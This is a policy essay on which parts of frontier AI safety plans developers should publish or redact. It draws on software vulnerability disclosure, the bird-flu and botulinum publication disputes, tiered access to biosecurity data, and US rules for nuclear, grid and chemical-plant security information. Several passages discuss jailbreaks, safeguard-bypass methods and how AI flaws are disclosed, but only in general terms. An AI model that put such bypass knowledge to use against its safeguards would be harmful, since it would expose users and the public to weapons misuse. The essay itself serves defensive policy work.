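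SB 53 is a partial remedy because it requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a developer promised in its framework to publish the result by July 1, missing that date could be a violation. The developer could still remove the promise in June by amending the framework. If the change was material, it would have to publish a justification, so the public would at least know that it had dropped the promise. A date set by law, or by an outside body that already had the full text, would be harder for the developer to avoid.

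A disclosure deadline of thirty or ninety days would not suit every part of a plan, because filters are much quicker to repair than buildings. It would make sense to base each deadline on the expected repair time and set it before the work begins.

### Where the comparison fails

Many weaknesses in AI models cannot be fixed as completely as a patch fixes a software bug. A developer that learns of a jailbreak can block the wording it has seen, but a different wording may still work. Retraining the model may make the jailbreak less reliable without stopping it.

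A deadline could therefore arrive while the weakness is as serious as ever. Publishing the method would then help attackers for a long time, and users would have no patch to install. But the developer could publish how serious the problem is, for instance that a certain type of jailbreak succeeds in 8% of attempts. That figure would help customers decide whether to rely on the model, and it wouldn't show anyone how to attack it.

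One flaw may also affect many developers. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, point out that jailbreaks often work on several companies' models. They found that the reporting of flaws in AI lags far behind software security, and proposed three changes:

- a standard form for reports of AI flaws, with rules of conduct for the researchers who look for them;
- disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect good-faith researchers from legal action;
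- shared channels for passing a report to everyone it affects.

Sharing reports of flaws between developers would let rivals fix their models too, but more people would know the secret. If each recipient had a 2% chance of leaking a report, the chance of a leak would be about 33% with twenty recipients. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties before publication, partly because it has seen such sharing increase the risk of leaks and slow down patches. A developer that withholds a flaw shared by other companies' models has to consider how long the slowest company will take to fix it, as well as how long its own fix will take.

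The comparison with software vulnerabilities is weakest when a plan describes a whole defence. Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw usually gives attackers little, because a real attack normally needs several flaws in sequence and the team has revealed only one. A detailed security plan could help attackers with several steps of a break-in at once by revealing how staff get access to the weights, what sets off the alarms and who responds at night.

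A vulnerability report is of little use to attackers once everyone has installed the patch, but details of a defence can stay useful to them for as long as the defence is in use. A guards' timetable, for example, helps a burglar as much after 90 days as on the first day if the guards still follow it. For defences that remain in use, a developer could set a date for reviewing the redaction instead of a date for publishing the text. At each review, it would have to release the passage or give a current reason for keeping it secret.

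## What do the disputes over publishing dangerous biology teach?

When biologists withhold part of a dangerous discovery, other scientists still need a way to see that part. In 2012 the US government failed to arrange such access for two papers on bird flu, and the journals published them in full. In 2013 researchers withheld the gene sequence for a toxin, and more than a year passed before other laboratories showed that existing medicine worked against it. Some biologists now give sensitive data to an independent body that decides who may read it. AI developers could do the same with the parts of their biological tests that are too dangerous to publish.

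### Two papers on bird flu

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that a team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had made the H5N1 bird flu virus contagious among ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The natural virus rarely infects humans, but about 60% of people with confirmed infections had died. Another virologist, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, 2018). Fouchier sent a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent one to *Nature*.

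The US government had funded both studies. Before publication, it asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review the manuscripts. The board unanimously recommended leaving out most of the experimental details. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the government's announcement of December 20, 2011. In it, the government asked the authors and journals to publish the general conclusions without the "methodological and other details that could enable replication of the experiments" by people who meant harm. The request was not binding, and board members called it unprecedented in the life sciences.

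The board wanted to warn governments that a pandemic strain was possible, so that they could prepare, without giving anyone instructions for making one. But laboratories that track bird flu had a good reason to want the details, because they could use them to check whether wild viruses were changing in the same way. The government therefore promised to set up secure access for people with a legitimate need.

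It never managed to do so for these papers. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, US policy since 1985 had allowed only two choices for basic research, open publication or classification. Classifying these studies was impractical because the researchers had done the work in an unclassified setting. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research*, add that after several months the board learned that redaction was not feasible, partly because export rules required the journals to publish all of the methods and results or none. US export controls generally exempt information that anyone can read, so publishing everything was legally simpler than redacting the papers and sending the missing pages to selected scientists abroad, which could have required a licence.

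Restricting access to the results also posed a diplomatic problem. Countries where bird flu circulates supply virus samples to foreign laboratories, and in 2011 they had agreed on terms for sharing the benefits. On December 30, the World Health Organization (WHO) warned that the new research must not undermine this agreement. A country that had supplied samples might reasonably object if the United States decided who could read the results.

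In February 2012 the WHO convened 22 experts, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. They discussed publishing redacted papers and giving the removed material to approved readers, but recognised that such a scheme would be hard to set up and regulate quickly (The Poultry Site, *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting*, 2012). They recommended delaying publication, then publishing in full (CIDRAP, *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*, 2012).

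### The second vote

When the NSABB met again on March 29 and 30, 2012, both authors had revised their papers. The board questioned them, saw unpublished data on the spread of the virus and received a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after further scientific corrections.

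The two sides disagreed mainly about what a reader could do with Fouchier's paper. The majority thought it would not soon help anyone cause harm, because the viruses it described did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The minority thought they appeared to be both. The majority also expected the data to improve bird flu tracking, but the minority doubted that existing tracking systems could catch such a virus before it spread.

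The board did not list the failed access scheme in its findings as a reason for changing its mind. But if redaction was no longer possible, as Casadevall and colleagues recall, members who had all preferred a redacted paper in December now had to choose between full publication and none. Some of the majority might have voted the same way anyway, since the text had changed. Both sides still wanted a way to share sensitive findings with selected readers, and the board wrote that the need for one "has never been more apparent".

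On April 20 the director of the National Institutes of Health and the US health secretary accepted the board's advice. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government to send the details outside the European Union. He at first refused to apply. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) says that publishing without a licence could have led to six years in prison and a $102,000 fine. Fouchier then applied under protest, and the government had granted the licence by April 27. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

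Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement in court. It lost on September 20, 2013, but an appeal court annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015. The appeal judges found that the lower court should never have heard the case, because Fouchier had already applied for and received the licence. The courts therefore left open whether the government could require a licence to publish basic research.

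A reviewer of AI plans could copy parts of the NSABB's second review. The board heard from the authors and from security officials, then published its vote and the minority's reasons, so outsiders could see that experts disagreed and over what. But the board could only give advice, and it had no way to hold the withheld text or pass it to others. It also began its review after Fouchier had described the experiment in public. The board itself said that institutions should deal with such risks early in a project, and certainly before a manuscript is ready. For an AI developer, that would mean consulting a reviewer when it designs a dangerous test, since there may be little time to negotiate over wording in the week before a model's release.

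### A toxin and its antitoxin

In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers by a team at the California Department of Public Health. The team believed it had found the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years. Botulinum toxin is one of the most poisonous substances known, and the team's tests suggested that existing antitoxins did not work against the new type. The team withheld the gene sequence because someone could have used it to make the toxin.

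The journal normally requires authors to deposit such sequences in a public database, but it made an exception. Branswell reported in *Scientific American* that the journal planned to publish the sequence once an antitoxin existed. Fouchier asked why the authors had not waited until then to publish anything. The journal's deputy editor replied that other scientists needed to know about the discovery.

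Casadevall and colleagues, several of whom had served on the NSABB, praised the decision in December 2013 as an example of responsible publishing. They also said it left open how other scientists would obtain the data to confirm the work and develop a treatment, who counted as a responsible scientist, who would preserve the data, and when the secrecy would end.

It was unclear who had approved the redaction. The journal's editorial said that a committee of government representatives had reviewed and approved the manuscripts. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, replied on behalf of the US health department that the government had never received the manuscripts. Officials had spoken to one of the authors but had not recommended withholding the sequence. The NSABB had no part in the decision. Readers of the editorial would have believed that an outside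 body had checked the papers, but apparently none had.

Other laboratories struggled to test the team's claim. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) waited two years for a sample of the bacteria, according to GBH's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014). Its scientists then tested the toxin on mice and nerve cells and found that an antitoxin already in the government's emergency stockpile neutralised it. The California team had used an older antitoxin, which the CDC study's lead author guessed might have been weaker.

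Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, who knew of the CDC's early results, published the sequence once the reason for secrecy no longer applied. Their paper appeared in December 2014, 14 months after the original papers, and the CDC's study followed in June 2015.

The team had withheld the sequence because it believed that no antitoxin worked, but other scientists could not easily check this without the sequence or the bacteria. Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB, still approved of keeping the sequence from the public. But he argued that the team could have shared it confidentially with other researchers, who instead had to work it out again from the bacteria. He thought an independent third party could hold such data, or a "sunset clause" could require its release after a set time (CIDRAP).

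An AI developer could make the same mistake. Suppose it finds a way to extract weapons advice from its model and withholds the method because "no current filter stops it". Another company might already have a filter that does. Unless that company or an independent tester can try the method, the developer may withhold it for years because of a danger that someone else could have removed in a week.

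### An independent holder for sensitive data

By 2025 one group of researchers had arranged access before publishing. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) described the work in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* that October. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for part of something dangerous, such as a toxin. The researchers, led by a team at Microsoft, used AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern, without making any of them in a laboratory. The screening software failed to recognise many of the new versions.

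As in coordinated disclosure, the researchers went to the makers of the screening software before publishing, and together they developed updates that caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The published paper explains the weakness and the fix but leaves out data and code that could help someone evade the screening.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, holds the missing material. It divides the material into tiers by how much harm each part could do. Summaries carry the least risk, detailed technical data carry more, and the software used to produce the redesigned proteins is in the most restricted tier.

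Anyone who wants access must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts then judges whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist and whether the project needs the material. The committee might give a researcher who studies screening policy the summaries but not the software. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to pass the material on.

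The scheme answers most of the questions that Casadevall and colleagues raised in 2013. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk falls, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft also provided money to keep it running. The table compares the scheme with the two earlier cases.

| | **Bird flu, 2011–12** | **Botulinum toxin, 2013** | **AI-designed proteins, 2025** |
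|---|---|---|---|
| **Material to be withheld** | Methods and detailed results | Gene sequence | Data and code |
| **Who chose to withhold it** | US government, on the NSABB's advice | Authors, with the journal's consent | Authors, with the journal's consent |
| **Access for other scientists** | Promised but never arranged | No arrangement for sharing the sequence | Application to IBBIS |
| **End of the secrecy** | Full publication after about six months | Publication after 14 months, once scientists knew an antitoxin worked | Declassification when the risk falls |

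A committee may still rely too heavily on an applicant's employer, refusing a capable student at a little-known university and approving a famous professor who is careless with files. A signed agreement may discourage leaks, but it cannot undo them. The scheme also covers only one study, whereas an AI developer may publish several plans and system cards a year. A body that kept the withheld parts of all of them would need many more reviewers.

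Other researchers want to apply tiered access more widely. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose it for AI tools used in biology, with stricter conditions for riskier ones. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends secure platforms for dangerous data, with a record of who has used them. Such a record would help investigators trace a leak and might make approved readers more careful.

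### Publishing too much or too little

Critics of publication point out that a dangerous method can be withheld now and published later, but nobody can take it back once thousands of people have copied it. Lewis and colleagues accept this as a reason for caution when the danger is uncertain, because underestimating the danger usually does more harm than overestimating it.

But they also think the decision should depend on the worst plausible outcome and on who needs the information. They judged that the worst likely use of the botulinum toxin was a terrorist attack rather than a global catastrophe. Wider access would probably have done more good than harm by speeding up the search for a treatment. A bird flu paper could, at worst, lead to a pandemic that killed millions, which justifies much more caution. Yet a natural virus could also cause such a pandemic, and withholding the details would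 leave the laboratories watching for it less prepared.

Late secrecy can also attract attention. By the time the NSABB asked for cuts, newspapers around the world were reporting that scientists had made bird flu more contagious. Anyone looking for a biological weapon could learn from those reports that the approach worked and that experts feared it.

Critics on both sides make valid points, and their arguments are compatible. Withholding is safer when a mistake could cause a catastrophe, but only if people who can reduce the danger can use the material in the meantime. A developer that shares a result with no one gains little from the delay. If it gives the result to five laboratories that can build a defence, it may be able to publish safely a year later.

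Scientists have usually ended up publishing the disputed research. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists disputes over the 1918 flu virus, two kinds of bird flu and horsepox in which editors and reviewers eventually allowed publication. Only a minority of life-science journals had written policies on such risks. Researchers also have strong personal reasons to publish, since universities seldom give tenure for unpublished work.

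AI developers, unlike biologists, have an incentive to withhold too much. A company earns little by describing its model's most dangerous abilities, and doing so may lose it customers or attract regulation. While biology reviewers often have to persuade scientists to publish less, reviewers of AI plans should expect to spend more time asking companies why they have withheld so much.

### Reporting biological tests of AI models

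The choice of what to withhold arises most directly in tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The public has good reason to ask how these tests work, but a realistic test question may contain dangerous information, and a correct answer may contain even more.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard, published in August 2025, has 28 criteria in six groups:

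- which threat the test concerns, and which scores would cause alarm or reassurance;
- how many questions it has, and who wrote and marked them;
- which version of the model the company tested, with which safeguards switched on, and how hard the testers tried to get good answers;
- the model's average and best scores, and how uncertain they are;
- how human experts did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison;
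- what the company concluded, what would have changed its mind and whether its staff disagreed.

A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting it partly. The total measures how well the company has described its tests. A company could get a high score for openly describing a poor test, though readers could then see that it was poor.

The standard's invented examples show why these details matter. In one, a model scores 47.3% under normal conditions and 63.7% with extra tools, more time and the best of five attempts. In another, a company decides before testing that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill. If both examples concerned the same test, a company that published only the 47.3% could declare its model safe. Readers who saw both scores would know that the model might still have the skill, and neither score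 would teach them how to make a weapon.

A score could still help an attacker choose a model. If one company reports that its model beats human experts at solving laboratory problems and a rival reports a much lower score, a lone attacker knows which to try. But the attacker could find out by trying both models, and officials need the score to decide whether the safeguards are strong enough.

McCaslin and colleagues would let companies hide the dangerous parts of a sample question. Their example omits the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps, but marked gaps show how many steps there were and roughly how many words they took. It also places the question in the 54th percentile for difficulty. A reader can tell that the test required a long technical answer and that the company had not chosen an unusually easy question.

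Some details, such as a method that gets past the model's safeguards, are too sensitive even for this treatment. A company can leave these out without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and says so in the report. That body must then provide a statement (McCaslin and colleagues call it an attestation) for the report.

This goes further than the redaction rules in California and New York, because someone outside the company reads the withheld text. It also avoids the confusion over the botulinum papers, because the outside body states its own position. In that case, the health department had to write to the journal to deny having given its approval.

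However, the standard is voluntary, and it calls only for an attestation "relevant to this information". An institute could satisfy that by confirming that it had received 31 withheld questions, but readers would still not know whether the company had good reason to withhold them. It would be more useful for the institute to state that it had read all 31, that publishing them would help an attacker, and that nothing in them contradicted the company's conclusion about the model.

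## What do security plans for power, chemical and nuclear plants teach?

US law keeps secret the details that would help someone attack a nuclear plant, the power grid or a chemical plant, and leaves much of the rest open to the public. The rules name the kinds of detail they protect, and some set a date when the secrecy ends. Officials have still withheld information that was old, harmless or merely embarrassing. AI developers could copy the categories and the end dates, but most would lack a government inspector who reads the full plan, which is a more important protection.

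### What the law protects

The US government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. That excludes most of what a private company writes about the fences and alarms at its own plant, so Congress and the regulators created separate categories for sensitive information that is not classified.

The strictest category is Safeguards Information, which concerns the physical protection of nuclear plants and materials. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2005), people must handle it much like classified information. The current rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information*, covers a plant's complete security plan, its patrol schedules and lock combinations, the size of its guard force and how long outside help would take to arrive. It covers drawings of the security system only if they show features that the public could not easily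 see.

To read Safeguards Information, a person needs a background check and a "need to know", meaning their work requires it. The protection lasts as long as the information fits the definition. Before releasing an old document, its holder must also check that nobody could combine it with public facts to work out something still protected.

The public can still learn how well the guards perform. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests each nuclear power plant with a mock attack at least once every three years. It reports the results to Congress every year in two versions, one classified and one unclassified.

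The electricity rules are looser. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the national grid, protects engineering details and weaknesses that could help someone plan an attack, but not the location of a power line or substation (Code of Federal Regulations, *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)*, 2020). A researcher or local official can ask to see protected material by explaining why they need it and signing a non-disclosure agreement.

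A company that wants this protection has to justify it and propose how long it should last. FERC's coordinator then decides whether the information qualifies. A designation expires after five years unless FERC renews it, and the coordinator can lift it sooner if the information could no longer be used to harm the grid.

Chemical plants follow a third set of rules, which protect one part of each plant's risk management plan.

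| | **Nuclear plants** | **Electricity grid** | **Chemical plants** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Protected** | Security plans, guard routines, hidden features of the security system | Engineering details and weaknesses useful for planning an attack | Estimates of how far an accident could spread and how many people it could reach |
| **Not protected** | Most findings from safety inspections | General location of equipment | Accident history, safety measures |
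| **Who may read the protected part** | People with a need to know and a background check | People who show a need and sign an agreement | Anyone, on paper and a few plants at a time |
| **End of protection** | When the information no longer fits the definition | Five years, unless renewed | No end date, unless the plant publishes the estimate itself |

### Worst-case accidents and reading rooms

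The Clean Air Act requires plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals to send a risk management plan to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The plan describes the plant's safety measures, recent accidents and emergency preparations, and estimates how an accident would affect the area outside the plant. For the worst case, a plant that stores a toxic gas must assume that its largest tank empties in ten minutes, in weather that stops the gas from dispersing. The plant then calculates how far a dangerous cloud could travel and how many people live within that distance.

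The EPA intended to put the plans on the internet. Security officials objected that a terrorist could search the scenarios for the whole country and choose the plant whose gas would reach the most people. In August 1999 the U.S. Congress passed the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), which blocked the release of the scenarios for a year while the government weighed the added risk of terrorism and other crime against the pressure that publication would put on plants to become safer. For example, people who learn that a waterworks' chlorine could reach their children's school may persuade the waterworks to switch to bleach, which permanently removes the danger.

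The act also required plants to hold a public meeting about their plans by February 2000. *Don't Forget Public Meeting For Risk Management Plans*, a legal note on FindLaw, called this a surprise because the rest of the act restricted what the public could see.

The EPA and Department of Justice issued the permanent rule in August 2000. It keeps the scenarios off the internet but lets anyone read them on paper in a federal reading room. Visitors show identification and sign in. They can read the scenarios for up to ten plants a month, located anywhere in the country, and for any plant that could affect the area where they live or work. They may take notes but may not remove anything, according to the EPA's instructions for *Federal Reading Rooms*.

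These limits let a resident read the scenarios for a few nearby plants but slow down a terrorist who needs to compare thousands to find the deadliest target. The scheme covers about 12,000 plants, so one person reading ten a month would take a hundred years to see them all. A hundred people could do it in a year, but each would have to sign a visitors' book every month.

The rule also set up a service that tells people whether an accident might affect a particular address. Someone buying a house can get a useful answer without seeing the scenario or learning which plant is involved.

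The reading rooms are probably too inconvenient for many of the people they were meant for. The EPA counted 55 rooms in 2025 for the whole United States and its territories. A resident of a small town may have to drive for hours to a federal building and copy out figures by hand, and few people will do that out of general concern.

The EPA has repeatedly widened and narrowed public access to the rest of the plans. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it took those sections off its website. In January 2017 it required plants to give information about their chemicals to anyone who asked. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2019) removed that duty, partly for security reasons, but kept a requirement to hold a public meeting after a serious accident. In 2024 the agency gave people who live or work within six miles of a plant a right to ask for the information, and put a searchable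 database of plants online, which it took down in April 2025.

The scenarios remained available in the reading rooms throughout. In August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public access to paper copies of off-site consequence analysis information* still required at least 50 of these rooms.

### How much public information would help an attacker

The EPA was one of many agencies that removed information after the 2001 attacks, often in a hurry. The government's mapping agencies later asked RAND how much public maps and data could help terrorists. *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004) summarizes RAND's finding that they would help very little.

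The researchers began with what attackers need to know. Attackers choosing a target need to know what exists and where it is, which is easy to find out. To plan the attack, they need recent details of the target's layout, weak points and guards, which are rarely public. Attackers can also adapt their plans to what they know. If they cannot find out where a plant's control room is, they can use a bigger bomb or pick another plant.

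The team then searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programmes, offices and projects that published geospatial information, such as maps, aerial photographs and descriptions of places. From these sources it chose the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain something sensitive. It proposed three tests for deciding whether to restrict a dataset:

- whether it would help someone choose a target or plan an attack;
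- whether an attacker could easily get the same information elsewhere, including by going to look;
- whether the gain in security would be worth the cost to everyone else who uses the data.

The results depended heavily on who judged the datasets. When mapping experts reviewed them on their own, 493 of the 629 (78%) seemed to contain something relevant to an attacker. After targeting specialists considered what attackers actually need, only 36 (6%) still seemed potentially useful, and none was essential to an attack. Only four (under 1%) were both useful and hard to replace from other sources. An AI developer that asks its own staff to mark whatever looks sensitive may get a similarly inflated list.

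The full RAND study shows how easily an attacker could find substitutes for official information. A federal website gave the location of Houchin, an oil platform off the California coast, and the depth of the water around it. Nautical charts also show the platform, because ships have to avoid it. A diving magazine described the swimming conditions there, a group of geologists had posted photographs of their tour, and an entire television episode took place on the platform. These unofficial sources would have been more useful to an attacker than the government's page.

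By the time of the study, agencies had withdrawn 39 of the datasets, including the four that passed both tests. The other 35 ranked low or lower, so withdrawing them had deprived the public of information while keeping little of use from terrorists. RAND accepted that these withdrawals may have been prudent just after the attacks, but advised the agencies to review them.

The researchers ranked the datasets by their own judgement, and they could not open two of the four most sensitive ones because these were already behind passwords. They did not study what an attacker could learn by combining datasets, but they found that about 40% of the 70 datasets with at least some significance were tools that let users compare many sites at once. As with the chemical scenarios, the comparison was more useful to an attacker than any single entry.

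### Secrecy that protected the agency

The Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers at US airports, can withhold unclassified details by labelling them Sensitive Security Information. By law, it may not use the label to hide a violation or prevent embarrassment. *Pseudo-Classification of Executive Branch Documents* (2014), issued by the leaders of both parties on the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, found that the agency had improperly used the label to avoid releasing information.

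In one case, news organisations asked for a video of Congressman Jason Chaffetz going through airport screening. The TSA office that specialised in these decisions found nothing sensitive in it. After a senior official objected, the agency blurred the part where an officer patted Chaffetz down and released the rest.

The TSA also released information that its own specialists wanted to protect. To reassure travellers about their privacy, it put images from its new body scanners on its blog, although the specialists had ruled them sensitive and feared that terrorists could study them for weaknesses. When a privacy group later asked for scanner images, the government withheld 2,000 of them. On other occasions, press officers told reporters that air marshals had been on a particular flight, information the agency normally kept secret.

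Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told the press in 2003 that the Transportation Security Administration planned to remove marshals from some flights despite a warning of hijackings. Members of Congress protested, and the agency reversed the plan. Three years later it labelled the information sensitive and fired MacLean for disclosing it. The Supreme Court later ruled that he could challenge the dismissal as a whistleblower.

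Much of the committee's evidence came from Andrew Colsky, a former head of the specialist office, and some of it was second-hand. But congressional auditors had found similar problems in 2005, when the agency had no written guidance on what counted as sensitive and did not regularly review old decisions. Congress responded with a law requiring that information more than three years old be released on request, unless the secretary of homeland security explains in writing why it must stay secret. The committee said the agency had improved after being investigated. However, POGO's *TSA Found to be Abusing Pseudo-Classification System (Again)* reports that the department's inspector general later accused the agency of "abusing its stewardship" of the label.

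The agency's rules let its administrator overrule the specialists as long as he explained the decision in writing, which he often failed to do. He had the final say and also the most to lose from bad publicity, as AI developers do when they redact their own plans.

### The names of utilities that broke the rules

A dispute over the electricity grid is harder to judge, because the regulators had a plausible security reason for withholding names. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) enforces cybersecurity rules for power companies under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). When NERC fines a company, it sends FERC a notice describing the violation and how the company is fixing it. FERC published these notices without the companies' names in 253 cases involving nearly 1,500 companies between July 2010 and July 2019, by the count of the campaigner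 who later sued for the names.

In 2006 FERC explained that disclosing even just a company's name could be dangerous because it might let attackers "focus on a particular entity" instead of trying companies at random. In Bostrom's terms, this is an attention hazard.

However, nobody had checked whether this was true of each name. FERC and NERC's *Joint Staff White Paper on Notices of Penalty* (2019) reports that NERC had been asking for secrecy since 2010, but that FERC staff did not assess any of these requests until 2018, when someone first filed a public records request for a name. Until then, FERC had kept the names secret because NERC had asked it to. Once staff assessed the requests, they released some of the names. The five-year limit was little help, because it applies to a formal designation and FERC had not made one.

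In the same paper, the staffs of both organisations proposed publishing each violator's name, the standard it broke and the size of the fine. They would keep everything else secret, including how the company broke the standard, which the public had previously been able to learn. They reasoned that these details were more useful to an attacker than the name, and that the two were most dangerous together.

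A year later they reversed the proposal, a change that Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen, a consumer group, described to Utility Dive as "a complete 180". In a second paper, they recommended publishing neither the names nor the redacted notices, because naming violators could expose vulnerable systems to attack. The public would have received less information than it did before the first proposal, which was meant to provide more.

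Michael Mabee, the campaigner, was still seeking the names in court in July 2025. His *Plaintiff Reply* (2022) pointed out that the violations were by then three to twelve years old and that the companies had long since fixed them. *5th Declaration of Michael Mabee* (2025) cites four security experts who reject FERC's claim that releasing the names would endanger people.

RAND's tests help show what the two sides disagree about. The companies' names pass the test of uniqueness, since an attacker could not easily get them elsewhere. Whether they are useful depends on whether a company that broke the rules in 2014 is still an easier target. It probably isn't if it fixed one faulty setting, but if it has broken the rules five times, its security may well be poor today, which an attacker would like to know. Its customers and the state officials who approve its prices would like to know too, because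 they can't press a company to improve without knowing which one it is.

The 2019 proposal seems the better compromise, at least for violations that companies have fixed. It would have let the public identify repeat offenders without giving attackers details they could use. FERC could have reduced the remaining risk by waiting a year or two before publishing each name.

### Britain's nuclear safety reports

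In Britain, the public can read much of the argument that a new type of reactor is safe. A company seeking approval for its design publishes its safety report online, after removing commercial secrets and anything that would help an attacker, and the public can comment. The Office for Nuclear Regulation reads the full version and publishes its own assessment, so readers learn what it concluded about the parts they can't see. The company has good reason to edit carefully, because disclosing information that could harm the security of a nuclear site can lead to seven years in prison.

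This works partly because accidents and attacks are different problems. An engineer can check whether a reactor would stay cool after a pump failed without knowing where the guards stand, and publishing the answer does not make pumps fail more often. AI plans are harder to divide this way. A classifier that blocks questions about weapons is a safety measure that people try to get around, so a full explanation of why it works may help them do so. The British method would better suit other parts of an AI plan, such as the evidence that a model does not act against its developer's intentions, though the developer might still have to leave out the exact tests.

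### What AI developers could copy

The nuclear and electricity rules specify in advance which kinds of detail companies can protect. California's redaction rules list only broad reasons, such as cybersecurity, and the developer decides what falls under them. A list for AI could borrow the nuclear rule's exception for anything the public can easily see. A developer could then keep its guards' patrol schedule secret, but not the topics its model refuses to discuss, because anyone with an account can find those out.

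The grid dispute shows that requiring a company to justify secrecy achieves little if no one reads the justification. For eight years, FERC had the power to reject NERC's requests but did not examine any of them. A regulator with too few staff to check every redaction in an AI plan could check a random sample as the plans came in, so that developers could not assume their redactions would go unchecked.

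Reading rooms would be of limited use for AI plans because they cannot protect a single secret. A visitor who reads that the loading bay is unwatched at 3 a.m. will remember it without notes. Reading rooms do protect large collections in which the danger comes from comparing thousands of entries, so a developer could sensibly use one for a large set of incident reports or test results that are each fairly harmless.

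The NRC's mock attacks are a better model for drills, because the public learns the results but not the methods. The NRC also runs the attacks itself and stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. These inspectors can read the security plan, compare it with what the guards do and demand changes. NERC and its regional partners audit power companies, and the EPA receives every chemical plant's worst-case scenario. When these bodies withhold something from the public, an official responsible for overseeing the risk has usually seen it.

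The NRC can read a nuclear plant's full security plan, but no US official has a comparable right to read a frontier AI developer's. The EU's AI Office does receive full plans from companies that sign its code. A nuclear plant whose alarms failed a drill could lawfully keep the details from its neighbours, and the NRC could still order it to repair them. If the hypothetical AI developer deletes the sentence about its failed drill, only its own managers can order a repair.

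## Which details should be published and which withheld?

Frontier developers should publish their risk thresholds, who makes each decision, their test results and how well their safeguards work. They should withhold the exact settings of those safeguards, the questions in their most dangerous tests and the layout of the sites where they keep model weights. It is harder to decide whether to publish incidents and known weaknesses, because the answer often changes once the developer has fixed the problem. Withholding trade secrets needs a separate justification, since it protects the developer and not the public.

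### Four questions about any detail

A developer can settle most cases by asking four questions about each detail in a draft:

- How much would it add to what an attacker already knows or could cheaply find out?
- How soon could the developer change the defence it describes?
- What could a reader not judge without it?
- Would a less specific statement serve that reader as well?

The questions about attackers and repairs borrow from Swire's model of secrecy and RAND's tests for public maps.

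Suppose a draft says, "We close an account after its third blocked request about nerve agents." An attacker would learn how many requests he can make from each account. He could also find this out by getting a few accounts closed, so the sentence would save him only a little time and money. The company could also change the limit within a day. A legislator needs to know that the company closes such accounts and roughly how fast, but not the exact limit. The company should therefore write, "We close accounts that repeatedly ask for help with chemical weapons, usually within a day."

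If a detail would give attackers almost nothing, the developer should publish it, even if few people will read it. If it would help attackers a lot and readers don't need it, the developer should leave it out. The hard cases are details that would be valuable to both attackers and honest readers. For these, the developer should first look for a less specific wording. If none works and the detail reveals a weakness that can be repaired within weeks or months, the developer can publish it after the repair. If the detail instead concerns a defence that will stay the same for years, someone outside the company has to read it on the public's behalf.

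When a developer removes a sentence from a published plan, it should record what an attacker could do with that sentence, alone or combined with other public facts. If its staff cannot name anything, they probably want to remove the sentence for some other reason.

### General risks and specific weaknesses

In the best-known official guidance, Bommasani and colleagues advised California that developers can publish general details about risks without undermining security, especially if the same risks have already appeared in other models. For "specific details about concrete vulnerabilities", they recommended coordinated disclosure, as in software security.

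They also argued that openness and security often do not conflict yet, because AI companies publish so little that they could reveal much more without becoming less secure. For example, the public often cannot tell whether a leading developer uses basic protections against theft by its own staff. A company could say whether it does without describing the protections.

Publishing general information and withholding specific details works well at the extremes. "Our model might help someone make a biological weapon" is a general risk, and the wording of a jailbreak is a specific vulnerability. But a specific detail can be harmless, such as the name of the executive who approves releases, and a general statement such as "We do not monitor our contractors" can be dangerous. A failure rate is also hard to classify. Disclosing that a filter misses 3% of dangerous requests reveals a real weakness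 in one company's product, but not which requests get through.

The table applies the four questions to twelve categories of detail. People could reasonably disagree about the rows marked "contested".

| Category | Publish | Withhold | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk thresholds** | The full definitions, with any numbers | Technical details of a weapon | Readers cannot tell when the company must act without them, and they reveal nothing about its defences |
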